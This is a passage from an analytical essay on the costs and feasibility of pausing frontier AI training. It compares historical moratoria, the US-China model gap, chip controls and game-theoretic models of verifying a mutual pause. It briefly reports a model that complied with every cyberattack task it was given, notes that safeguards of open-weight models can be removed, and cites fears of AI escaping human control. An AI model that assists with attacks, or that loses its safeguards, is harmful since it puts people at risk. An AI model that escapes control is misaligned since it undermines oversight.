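*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a larger effect on phone apps. It examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of them disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of the market, the economists estimated that users would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps, because nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so fewer launches lead to fewer successful apps.

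The number of apps fell, but it is less certain that the law caused the fall. The law covered any app with European users, so the study had no unaffected apps for comparison. Google was also clearing out its store in those years, removing more than 700,000 apps in 2017 for breaking its rules. Some of the apps that left had hardly any users. The estimate also leaves out the value of the privacy that people gained.

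The law also strengthened the largest companies for a time. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and the outside services they use, such as advertising and visitor counting. In the week after the law took effect, the sites used 15 percent fewer of these services for visitors from the EU. Sites were more likely to drop small suppliers, which left Google and Facebook with a larger share of the market. Both effects had faded by the end of the year.

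GDPR is a better guide to writing AI rules than to estimating the cost of a pause. It imposed paperwork on every small company that handled personal data, whereas the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would apply only to systems far beyond a typical start-up's budget. Companies that build products on other firms' models would need those models to stay available, so the bill's ban on models with "precursor" traits could hurt them more than its halt to training.

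### The gene-splicing moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that used DNA from tumor viruses.

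Researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume with precautions matched to the danger, but they ruled out the riskiest experiments. In June 1976 the U.S. National Institutes of Health turned the precautions into rules for the scientists it funded. Biologists used the interval to develop weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, so that a leak would do little harm.

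The recombinant DNA industry formed almost at once. Genentech, the first large company built on the technique, opened in April 1976 and made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved the insulin in 1982. A local halt did no obvious lasting damage either. Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about seven months from mid-1976, then allowed them under a city ordinance. The city later became one of the world's largest centers of biotechnology.

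These events show that a short pause need not seriously damage a young industry. The cost of the delay is unknown because nobody knows how much sooner the first products would have arrived without the pause. Most people with diabetes already had insulin from pigs and cattle, which would have limited the harm even if the moratorium delayed the new insulin by the full seven months.

Pausing was also far easier in 1974 than it would be for AI labs. A small community of scientists, mostly at universities, did the work, and public money paid for much of it. They had no customers, lenders or stock market value to lose, and they paused only a few kinds of experiment. AI labs compete for revenue and owe hundreds of billions of dollars for computing. The strongest parallel is in how the biologists used the time. They knew which precautions they needed to develop and could restart once they had them.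 A pause on AI would need a similar list of work to finish.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Europe's restrictions on the same technology in farming lasted much longer. From October 1998 to May 2004 the EU approved no new genetically modified crops, because several national governments refused to approve any until the EU had stricter rules. Farmers elsewhere kept planting them, and the worldwide area grew from about 28 million hectares to 81 million over the same period.

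Laboratory research remained legal in Europe, but companies cut it back. Applications for field trials fell by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001. In a survey for the European Commission, about six in ten companies said they had canceled research projects on modified organisms in the previous four years, and they blamed unclear rules and an uncertain market. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stopped developing crops meant only for Europe.

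Low demand was a cause alongside the regulations. European supermarkets had removed genetically modified food from their shelves because shoppers didn't want it, and BASF blamed a lack of acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians. A company with willing customers might have waited for the rules to change.

The crop case suggests that limits on selling AI could push research abroad. European companies could still do the research, but they stopped because they no longer expected to sell the results, and the work moved to countries where they could sell them. A training pause would let labs keep their customers but bar them from building the next product. It would push research abroad only if labs could train there and still sell to their existing customers, and a law that also barred the sale of models trained abroad would remove much of that incentive.

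Europe also lost less when the industry left than it would have lost without the technology. European farmers kept feeding their animals imported soybeans, most of them genetically modified, so they benefited from seeds developed elsewhere. The companies and scientists who left bore more of the loss.

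## Competition between countries and between firms

Opponents of a pause argue that a lead in AI brings lasting advantages, that a country which pauses loses its lead, and that its rivals will not pause. They also doubt that a country could rely on foreign AI as European farmers relied on foreign soybeans. Sellers had no reason to refuse the farmers, but the United States and China treat AI as a military technology as well as a product. Smaller AI companies add that a freeze would decide the competition between firms in favor of whichever was ahead when it began.

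### What a national lead is worth

Sales of the leading models are still small relative to the economy. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in around $100 billion a year, about 0.3 percent of American GDP. If Chinese labs overtook them and won half of that business, the United States would lose sales worth about one month of ordinary growth. This estimate excludes the fall in share prices, and the loss would be larger in a few years if the labs keep growing.

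The labs themselves have far more to lose. Z.ai, one of China's strongest developers, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By the end of that year, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about 85 times as high. But a Chinese lab that reached the frontier might not earn as much. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks China's AI industry could stay unprofitable until 2030 because more than 1,100 language models compete there in a price war, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

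Most of the economic gain comes from using AI, and a country can use AI that it did not build. In the World Economic Forum's survey of chief economists, 69 percent expected Chinese language models to catch up fully with American ones within a year. The Forum still described AI as the leading source of optimism for the world economy, and expected the size of the benefits to depend on how widely industries adopt it, according to The Tribune (2026). Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their best models, so anyone can download and run them. If one of these models overtook the American ones, American firms could use it unless the US government banned it.

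Losing the lead could harm security, which is a better reason to fear it than lost sales. CAISI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building a working cyberattack, and the model refused none of them. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, and anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can remove its safeguards. If models like this became the strongest while American labs paused, criminals would have better tools and the pause would have made the world less safe.

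### How far behind Chinese models are

The American lead in test scores looks tiny. Stanford HAI wrote in April 2026 that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely." The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the difference at 2.7 percent, although private investment in AI was 23 times as large in the United States as in China. In October Lea calculated a gap of 3 percent on LiveBench, a collection of questions and puzzles, down from 15 percent earlier in the year.

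Much of the American lead over China doesn't show up in percentage scores because both countries' models now find many test questions easy. CAISI (2026) compared V4 Pro, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro solved 97 percent and GPT-5.5 solved all of them. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

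DeepSeek's V4 Pro seemed about two months behind the American frontier on the tests in the company's own report, and about eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI's estimate is more believable, even though CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which enforces the controls on chip exports and has an interest in showing that they work. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and no developer could have trained a model on the unpublished ones.

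Other estimates of the gap in months mostly agree with this one. Epoch AI has compared the two countries' best models since 2023, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, did the same for cyberattack tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports November scores on an index that combines many tests.

| Source | Chinese model | Distance behind the best American models |
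|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best at each date since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyberattacks |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months on cyberattacks |
| The Business Times | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September 2026 | 3 percent on LiveBench |
| Tom's Hardware | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 47 points against 65 |

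The American lead also changes quickly. In July Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on general tests. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, after several American labs released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that even in July it was significantly behind the newest frontier models on hacking. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has found that the lag on cyberattack tasks is shrinking. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, while open models released in the first nine months of 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

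A lead of roughly half a year is therefore a fair estimate. The Forum's economists expected the lead to disappear by mid-2027, but they answered soon after Kimi K3's success and before the United States tightened its chip controls in November.

### Chips and copied answers

How long the lead would last during an American pause depends partly on how Chinese labs have kept up. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so some Chinese labs rent them in other countries' data centers. A Commerce Department rule restricted this practice on November 19, 2026. Foreign data centers now need a license to supply Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Operators that already do so have until February 17,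 2027, to get permission, and officials will decide case by case.

The limit is low. An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a real training run, so 750 of them would take about 13 months to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for the Sanders and Casar pause. A Chinese lab without a licensed supplier would have to train its largest models in China.

Moonshot rents most of its training capacity and prefers to rent it abroad. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that if it loses all overseas access, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model in November, but may now have to wait until early 2027 or later. These accounts come from unnamed people. Not every lab is so exposed. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Voice of America that other Chinese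 developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic chips (VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026)).

China's domestic chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin chip does about 25 times as many low-precision calculations a second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT. Triolo called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

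Chinese labs have also learned from American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's gains. But people familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot told Reuters that American safeguards against distillation had slowed both companies, which suggests that the practice matters. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects these safeguards to delay smaller updates first, and the limits on computing power to delay the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

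The United States could pause training and keep the controls in force, as Amodei's pacing plan would. Chan expects the American lead to widen in the near term, but thinks the move to domestic chips could make China's industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Z.ai has already found a partial way around the chip shortage. It says that GLM-5.4, released in November with 750 billion parameters, matches models about three to four times its size.

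### How long a paused leader would stay ahead

If followers learn from the leader, they should slow down when the leader stops. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts this into a model that extends the one in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* from a single country to a leader and a follower. The follower improves through its own research, at a speed *a*, and by learning from the leader, which closes a fraction *δ* of the remaining gap *G* each month. Its total speed is *a* + *δG*. When the leader halts, *G* shrinks, so there is less and less to learn, and the follower catches up after

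ln(1 + *u*) / *δ* months,

where *u* is *δG*/*a* at the moment of the halt, the ratio of learning to the follower's own research.

Gan took two numbers from the AI Futures Project. The follower is six months behind, and it would need about twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped. In the simplest version of the model, where research speeds stay constant, these numbers imply that *u* is about 3.9 and *δ* about 13 percent. With these values, the follower gets 80 percent of its progress from the leader when the halt begins. After six months it has closed about 70 percent of the gap, but the remaining 30 percent takes another six months because by then it relies mostly on its own research.

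Gan assumed the twelve months and fitted the model to them, so they are not evidence that a one-year pause would be safe. The reports about distillation support the general idea that followers rely on the leader, but nobody has measured how much. In Gan's calculations, a follower using only its own research would catch up in 6 months, and one that also had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4.

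A leader that slows down instead of stopping stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which in the full model runs at about 13 percent of the leader's top speed. Because research speed rises only with the square root of computing, the leader could cut the share of its computing spent on making models more capable from 50 percent to less than 1 percent and still stay ahead. But its lead would become so small that it would have almost no time to react if the follower sped up.

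Chip controls and better security would lengthen a safe pause, but not by much. Chip controls that cut the follower's own research speed by a quarter would extend it from twelve months to 13.5, and security that halved the rate at which the follower learns from the leader would extend it to 14.9.

### Pausing alone and pausing together

Gan also calculated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in either country. The calculation starts from the AI Futures Project's guess that a single country developing at full speed faces a 75 percent risk. Because that figure is a guess, the differences between the rows below matter more than the levels. For the first column of results, Gan assumed that the danger ends everywhere once one country builds AI better than the top human experts in every field, for example because it uses that AI for defense. For the second, Gan assumed that both countries continue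 until each has built such AI.

| What the countries do | Danger ends when one country gets there | Both countries continue |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader caps its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Leader's researchers must use older models | 87% | 97% |
| Leader spends 5% of computing on capabilities, 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
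| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

Two of the milder rules are worse than racing in the first column. They slow the leader mostly at the end, when models are most dangerous, and the follower, whose program is less careful, then catches up. The rule about older models resembles the waiting period Amodei has proposed. If Gan is right, such a wait is risky unless China observes it too.

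A one-year pause lowers the risk to 27 percent if it is mutual and to 29 percent if the leader pauses alone, so an agreement adds little safety. The larger difference is that a country pausing alone for a year uses up its lead, while under an agreement it keeps its lead and can continue the pause. The competitiveness claim is therefore a strong objection to a long pause by one country, but it hardly applies to a pause that the main rival also observes.

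An agreement also becomes harder to keep the longer the pause lasts. The gap in capability stays the same while both countries pause, but Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months, so a country that cheats later can close the gap faster. A follower that cheated at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch the leader, compared with 8.6 months if it cheated after one year and 5.7 months after two.

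To find out when this breaks an agreement, Gan gives each government a payoff for every outcome:

- 3.2 if it secretly continues while the other waits
- 2.5 if both keep to the pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while the other continues

Without inspections, both governments race and receive 1.0, for the same reason that two competing labs both release a model early. If inspectors would catch a violation in time with probability *p*, and the other country would then resume its own program, cheating yields *p* × 1.0 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2 on average. This is less than the 2.5 from complying once *p* exceeds 32 percent, so inspectors can deter cheating even if they would miss most violations.

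Inspectors have to work faster as the follower's catch-up time shrinks, so inspections become more expensive. Each country gains 1.5 from keeping the pause, and on the same scale the inspections cost it 0.86 at the start and 1.8 after two years. The cost passes the gain just before month 19, after which neither government would pay. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement could last until about month 32, and if they cost twice as much it could never begin. At the original cost, it could last until about month 25 if both sides also committed to equal safety research and inspectors checked that too.

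Gan calls the payoffs illustrative, so month 19 is not a forecast. The result also depends on how large governments think the danger is. If they believe the 75 percent figure, the leader would be too frightened to restart during the first six months, so its threat to do so would not deter anyone. If they put the risk at 25 percent, they value a pause so little that the agreement fails almost immediately at the original cost of inspections. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, which is much longer than most versions of this agreement last.

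Slower growth in computing and cheaper inspections would help most. If chips stopped accumulating, the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months for as long as the pause lasted. But that would require halting most data center construction, which would cost more than pausing training alone.

### Would China agree?

Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, wants to negotiate a freeze with China. Both countries would stop training and releasing new models until they could be sure that leading AI systems would not escape human control. According to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, she wrote in *The New York Times* that America should try to win the race if it can do so safely, but that Americans have more in common with people in China than with AI agents "who might control us all". The competitive argument against a pause assumes that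 rivals would keep training, which they would not do under her proposal. The freeze would cost labs more than a pause on training alone, because they could not earn money from models they had finished but not yet released.

Amodei accepts that global pacing needs China's participation. He says an agreement must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be so limited that a violation would not threaten a country's military survival. Gan's calculation suggests that deterrence does not require ironclad verifiability, though a government that feared for its survival might not accept a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat.

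Beijing reacted with hostility to the September proposals. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Like the attack in the *Global Times*, his statement is good evidence that China rejects a slowdown designed to keep it behind, but it gives little indication of how China would respond to an offer on equal terms. Chinese officials have also warned of AI-driven threats to security and governance, The Korea Times reports, though these warnings do not commit the government to act.

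Equal terms would be hard to define while one side is ahead. Gan's example gives each country half of the control over the future if both race. If the leader could expect 55 percent, the follower would gain less from the pause and have more reason to cheat. The agreement would then last less than 11 months instead of almost 19. At 60 percent, it would last about three months. Washington could offer to relax its chip controls in return for a freeze, but a follower with more computing power would catch up faster if it broke its promise.

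Other countries also have capable labs. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. If only the United States and China paused, such a lab could catch up with the leading models within about a year. The US government has some power to prevent this because many labs train on American-designed chips. The November rule already requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

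### Would a freeze protect the leading labs?

Bellamy opposes a freeze because of its effect on competition between firms, telling NPR that "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share." Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said that a slowdown arranged privately among the labs would lock in the advantage of the few that already have the most computing, money and customers. Perplexity, an AI company in San Francisco, recommended skepticism whenever a company asks for rules that protect its position. Alvaro Bedoya, a member of the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, said that smaller companies could become unable to win customers with a better product and would then have to sell themselves to a leader or close.

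Their argument is sound if a freeze holds every lab at its present level. A pause that only forbids models stronger than the best existing one does nearly the opposite, because the leaders must stop while other labs may continue until they catch up. Bellamy's institute could then close its six-month gap, though the last part would be slow if it had relied on learning from the leaders.

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. They warn that if open models stay good enough at a fraction of the price, the leading labs' profit margins could collapse. Capping AI capabilities at today's level would make that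 more likely, so a lab that asks for a cap is putting its main advantage at risk.

The leaders would keep their other advantages. They could use their idle training machines to serve more customers and cut prices, and a rival with an equally good model might be unable to match them. This reply therefore only partly answers Frosst's point about computing, money and customers.

The Sanders and Casar bill would keep labs in their current competitive positions, because its limit of 10²⁵ operations would block new models far weaker than those already on sale. At the speed assumed above, a training run of that size takes about 7 million chip-hours, which cost $14 million to $21 million at $2 to $3 an hour. A company of Cohere's size can afford this, and would need to spend far more to match the leaders. If Casar is right that people could keep using today's models, the leaders' products would stay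 on the market and no one could build an equal. If regulators instead strictly enforced the bill's ban on "precursor" traits, the strongest models would be withdrawn first, and the leaders would suffer most.

Lawmakers could exempt smaller developers by raising the computing threshold. On the same assumptions, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would cost between $1.4 billion and $2.1 billion, which only the richest companies could afford. But a limit on computing becomes less reliable as methods improve, as Z.ai's claim for its smaller model illustrates. A limit on capability would apply to any lab whose model comes close to the frontier. It would be harder to avoid, but regulators would have to test every model that might qualify.

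Letting followers catch up would also put the most dangerous abilities into the hands of more companies, some of them less careful than the leaders. When the pause ended, more labs would be competing at the same level, each with less room to be cautious. Gan found the same pattern between countries, where an agreement between near equals needs more inspection and fails sooner than one between a clear leader and a follower.

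### The consumers' lawsuit

Four people who use AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in federal court in September 2026. According to NPR, they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which would also slow improvements to the subscriptions customers pay for.

American antitrust law punishes agreements between competitors, and similar public statements do not necessarily amount to an agreement. The executives who endorsed a slowdown in September did not share a plan for carrying it out, and Anthropic later decided on its own to postpone a training run. The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if the labs carried out Amodei's second step by themselves, with common limits on how fast they develop new models. Amodei anticipated this when he asked for government help where the law stands in the way. If Congress ordered the same limits,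 companies that obeyed would not be conspiring. The suit is therefore an argument against leaving a slowdown to the labs, but it has little bearing on a pause imposed by law.

The plaintiffs' complaint also fits poorly with Cohere's. If only the four defendants slow down, their subscribers wait longer for better models, while Cohere and other smaller labs outside the alleged deal gain time to catch up and win those subscribers.
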